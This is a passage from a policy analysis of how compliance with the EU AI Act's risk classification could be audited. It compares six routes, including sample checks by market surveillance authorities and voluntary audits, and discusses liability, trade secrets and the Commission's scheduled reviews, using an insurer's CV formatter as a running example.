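The EU has already connected the AI Act and the Digital Services Act for AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine. Recital 32 of the Omnibus calls the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

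This connection does not amount to an audit of risk levels. Suppose a very large platform offers employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The platform's auditor checks whether it has met its duties under the Digital Services Act, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. The auditor could find that assessment satisfactory without checking whether the platform had labelled the tool high-risk under the AI Act. Under Recital 32, authorities also need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. An official who learned about a wrong label from an auditor's confidential evidence might therefore be unable to use that evidence to enforce the AI Act.

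The main weakness of a yearly audit is the cost of checking so much ordinary software. Paid auditors might also avoid giving a clear opinion on the CV formatter, as most auditors did on the platforms' risk duties.

### Outside experts working for the authority

Market surveillance authorities could start sample checks without a new law. Under Article 80(1), an authority must evaluate an exempt system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. Article 80(8) also lets it make "appropriate checks", particularly using the EU database. An authority could therefore probably check randomly selected entries and open a formal evaluation when a check raised doubts.

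Outside experts could do much of the work. The Omnibus explicitly lets the AI Office appoint external experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. National authorities have no equivalent clause, but they can obtain help in other ways:

- They can call on the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, though they may have to pay its members.
- They can ask for technical advice from the AI testing centres that the Commission has to designate under Article 84.
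- They can hire consultants or audit firms, if national law and their budgets allow it.

Suppose an expert reviews the CV formatter's exemption file for the national authority, runs some old CVs through the tool and finds that it removes parental leave from them. The authority can then order the insurer to meet the high-risk requirements. If a vendor sold the same tool in several countries, the authority would have to inform the Commission and the other member states, and the vendor would have to correct the tool throughout the EU.

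Authorities could have trouble getting the information they need for an audit. Article 74(12) gives them full access to documentation and training data for "high-risk AI systems", but a provider might object that its system is not high-risk, which is what the authority wants to check. The authority could still demand the exemption file under Article 6(4) and use its general powers under EU market surveillance law, but it might have to argue for any further access.

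Unregistered systems would still come to the authority's attention only through a complaint, an incident or a wider investigation.

### Voluntary checks

Organisations can pay for an audit of their risk levels without waiting for lawmakers. A firm that audits the insurer's quality management could spend an extra day checking the risk levels of the CV formatter and the chat assistant. It should report the result separately, so that readers do not assume every quality management certificate includes this check.

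Customers can also demand an audit. A hospital that buys recruitment software could require the vendor to provide an independent report on the software's risk level and to pay for a new one after major changes. Large public buyers could make this a standard condition, which would influence vendors far beyond those buyers' own contracts. But the insurer runs its six systems for itself, so they have no buyer who could demand an audit. A company that buys life cover for its employees might ask about the pricing model, but it has little reason to ask about the CV formatter.

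Companies that insure software vendors against lawsuits could offer a discount to vendors whose risk levels have been audited. They would first need evidence that these vendors face fewer or smaller claims, which could take years to collect.

Voluntary audits will mainly find honest mistakes at careful companies. A provider that suspects it has assigned the wrong risk level can decline to hire an auditor, or submit only the systems it is sure about.

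### The six routes compared

| Route | What it requires | Which of the insurer's systems it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies for more listed uses | Delegated acts under Articles 43(6) and 30(2) | Applicant ranker and life-insurance pricing model | Covers only systems already labelled high-risk |
| Audit as a condition of the exemption | Delegated act under Article 6(6) | CV formatter, if the insurer claims the exemption | Probably unlawful |
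| Outside checks of exemption files | Amendment to Article 6(4) | CV formatter, if the insurer claims the exemption | Providers can deny that a system is on the list |
| Yearly audit of the organisation | Amendment adding new duties to the Act | All six | Cost, and too few auditors |
| Outside experts working for authorities | Staff and money, but no new law | CV formatter, if registered; others after a complaint | Misses unregistered systems |
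| Voluntary checks | Demand from customers or the organisation itself | Whichever the insurer submits | Providers with doubtful labels can stay away |

The routes can be combined. Authorities could begin sample checks as soon as the high-risk rules apply, and their results would help lawmakers decide whether compulsory audits are worth the cost.

### Double audits, trade secrets and liability

The financial supervisor already oversees the insurer's pricing model, so a separate AI auditor might ask for many of the same documents. The Omnibus reduces this kind of duplication for AI in products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law gives equal or better protection, so that providers can skip the matching AI Act duties. This does not help the insurer, because its pricing model is high-risk under Annex III. A law on audits could let the supervisor and the AI authority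 rely on the same report. It would also have to let them share the evidence, to avoid the problem that recital 32 creates for platforms.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. Authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential. They can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and if other tests and audits have failed or proved insufficient. An auditor hired by the insurer is bound only by the confidentiality terms in the contract, so lawmakers would need to set similar rules for compulsory private audits.

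Deciding who should pay for a wrong opinion is harder. If an auditor wrongly approves the CV formatter, parents who lost interviews may want compensation. If the auditor wrongly calls it high-risk, the insurer may spend a lot on unnecessary compliance. Auditors will hedge their opinions if they fear lawsuits from both sides, but may become careless if they face no liability. A sensible compromise would make them liable for skipping a required check, such as testing the formatter on long CVs, but not for a reasonable reading of "narrow". Article 75 also doesn't specify who would compensate people for the mistakes of a notified body working on behalf of the Commission.

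### Whether an auditor's opinion would bind the authority

Under the present Act, an auditor's opinion would not bind anyone. Article 80 gives the decision to the market surveillance authority, which must apply the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. An authority can find that a system breaks the rules even if a notified body has certified it.

Lawmakers should probably keep auditors' favourable opinions non-binding on the authority. If these opinions were binding, providers would have a strong reason to look for lenient auditors, and a mistaken approval could leave applicants without protection for years.

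The opinion could still affect the fine. Under Article 99(7), authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, what measures the company had taken, and whether it reported the problem itself. An insurer that gave an auditor all the facts and followed the advice could show it acted in good faith. If the insurer had ignored a warning that its formatter was high-risk, the authority could much more easily prove that the insurer meant to avoid the requirements.

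This could make the Act a better deterrent. In the earlier example of random checks, the authority could prove intent in one case out of four, and the fine had to be nearly six times the cost of compliance to make a wrong label unprofitable. If auditors' warnings let the authority prove intent in three cases out of four, a fine of about twice that cost would be enough.

Companies might avoid voluntary audits because an authority could later use the findings against them. Authorities could reduce this fear by promising lower fines to companies that promptly report and correct their mistakes.

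### When the Act's own reviews could raise the question

Article 112 sets dates for the Commission to review the Act, and several of the reviews could lead to a proposal on audits.

| Deadline | What the Commission reviews | Relevance to audits of risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | The Annex III list and the banned practices | Changes which systems need a new classification |
| 2 August 2028 | Supervision, including authorities' resources and the fines they have imposed | Could lead to checks of exemption files or yearly audits |
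| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers, and voluntary codes of conduct | Could expand the use of outside experts or voluntary checks |
| 2 August 2029 | The structure of enforcement, and whether the EU needs a new agency | Could create a public body to assign and pay auditors |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years | Could draw on several years of results |

The reviews due in August 2028 come only eight months after the rules for listed uses take effect, so authorities would have to start sample checks almost immediately to provide useful figures in time. The Commission must also report on its delegated powers by about November 2028, and that report would be a natural place to explain whether it intends to use Article 43(6).

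Article 112(11) also requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. This methodology is meant for deciding which uses belong on the Act's lists. It could show whether motor-claims fraud detection should be added to Annex III, but an auditor could not use it to classify the CV formatter.

### Proposals now before the EU institutions

No proposal for independent audits of risk levels appears to be before the EU institutions. The nearest initiative is a planned "European product act", which concerns product law in general and would bring together revisions of the rules on standards, market surveillance and the New Legislative Framework (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The revision includes "updating the rules on notified conformity assessment bodies", according to the Commission's description as quoted on Europalov's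 Norwegian page about EU product rules, *EUs regelverk for varer*.

These revisions could help indirectly. New rules on notified bodies might increase the supply of assessors, and stronger market surveillance powers might help authorities check systems whose providers deny that they are high-risk. But Jacobs and colleagues, whose article appeared in July 2026, knew of no specific proposal. They add that any new assessment procedures would have to be written into the individual product laws before taking effect.

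The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, could raise the subject of audits. At its meeting on 16 November, the AI Office asked for its views on AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members also discussed the Forum's future work, so they could still suggest audits before the 2028 reviews.
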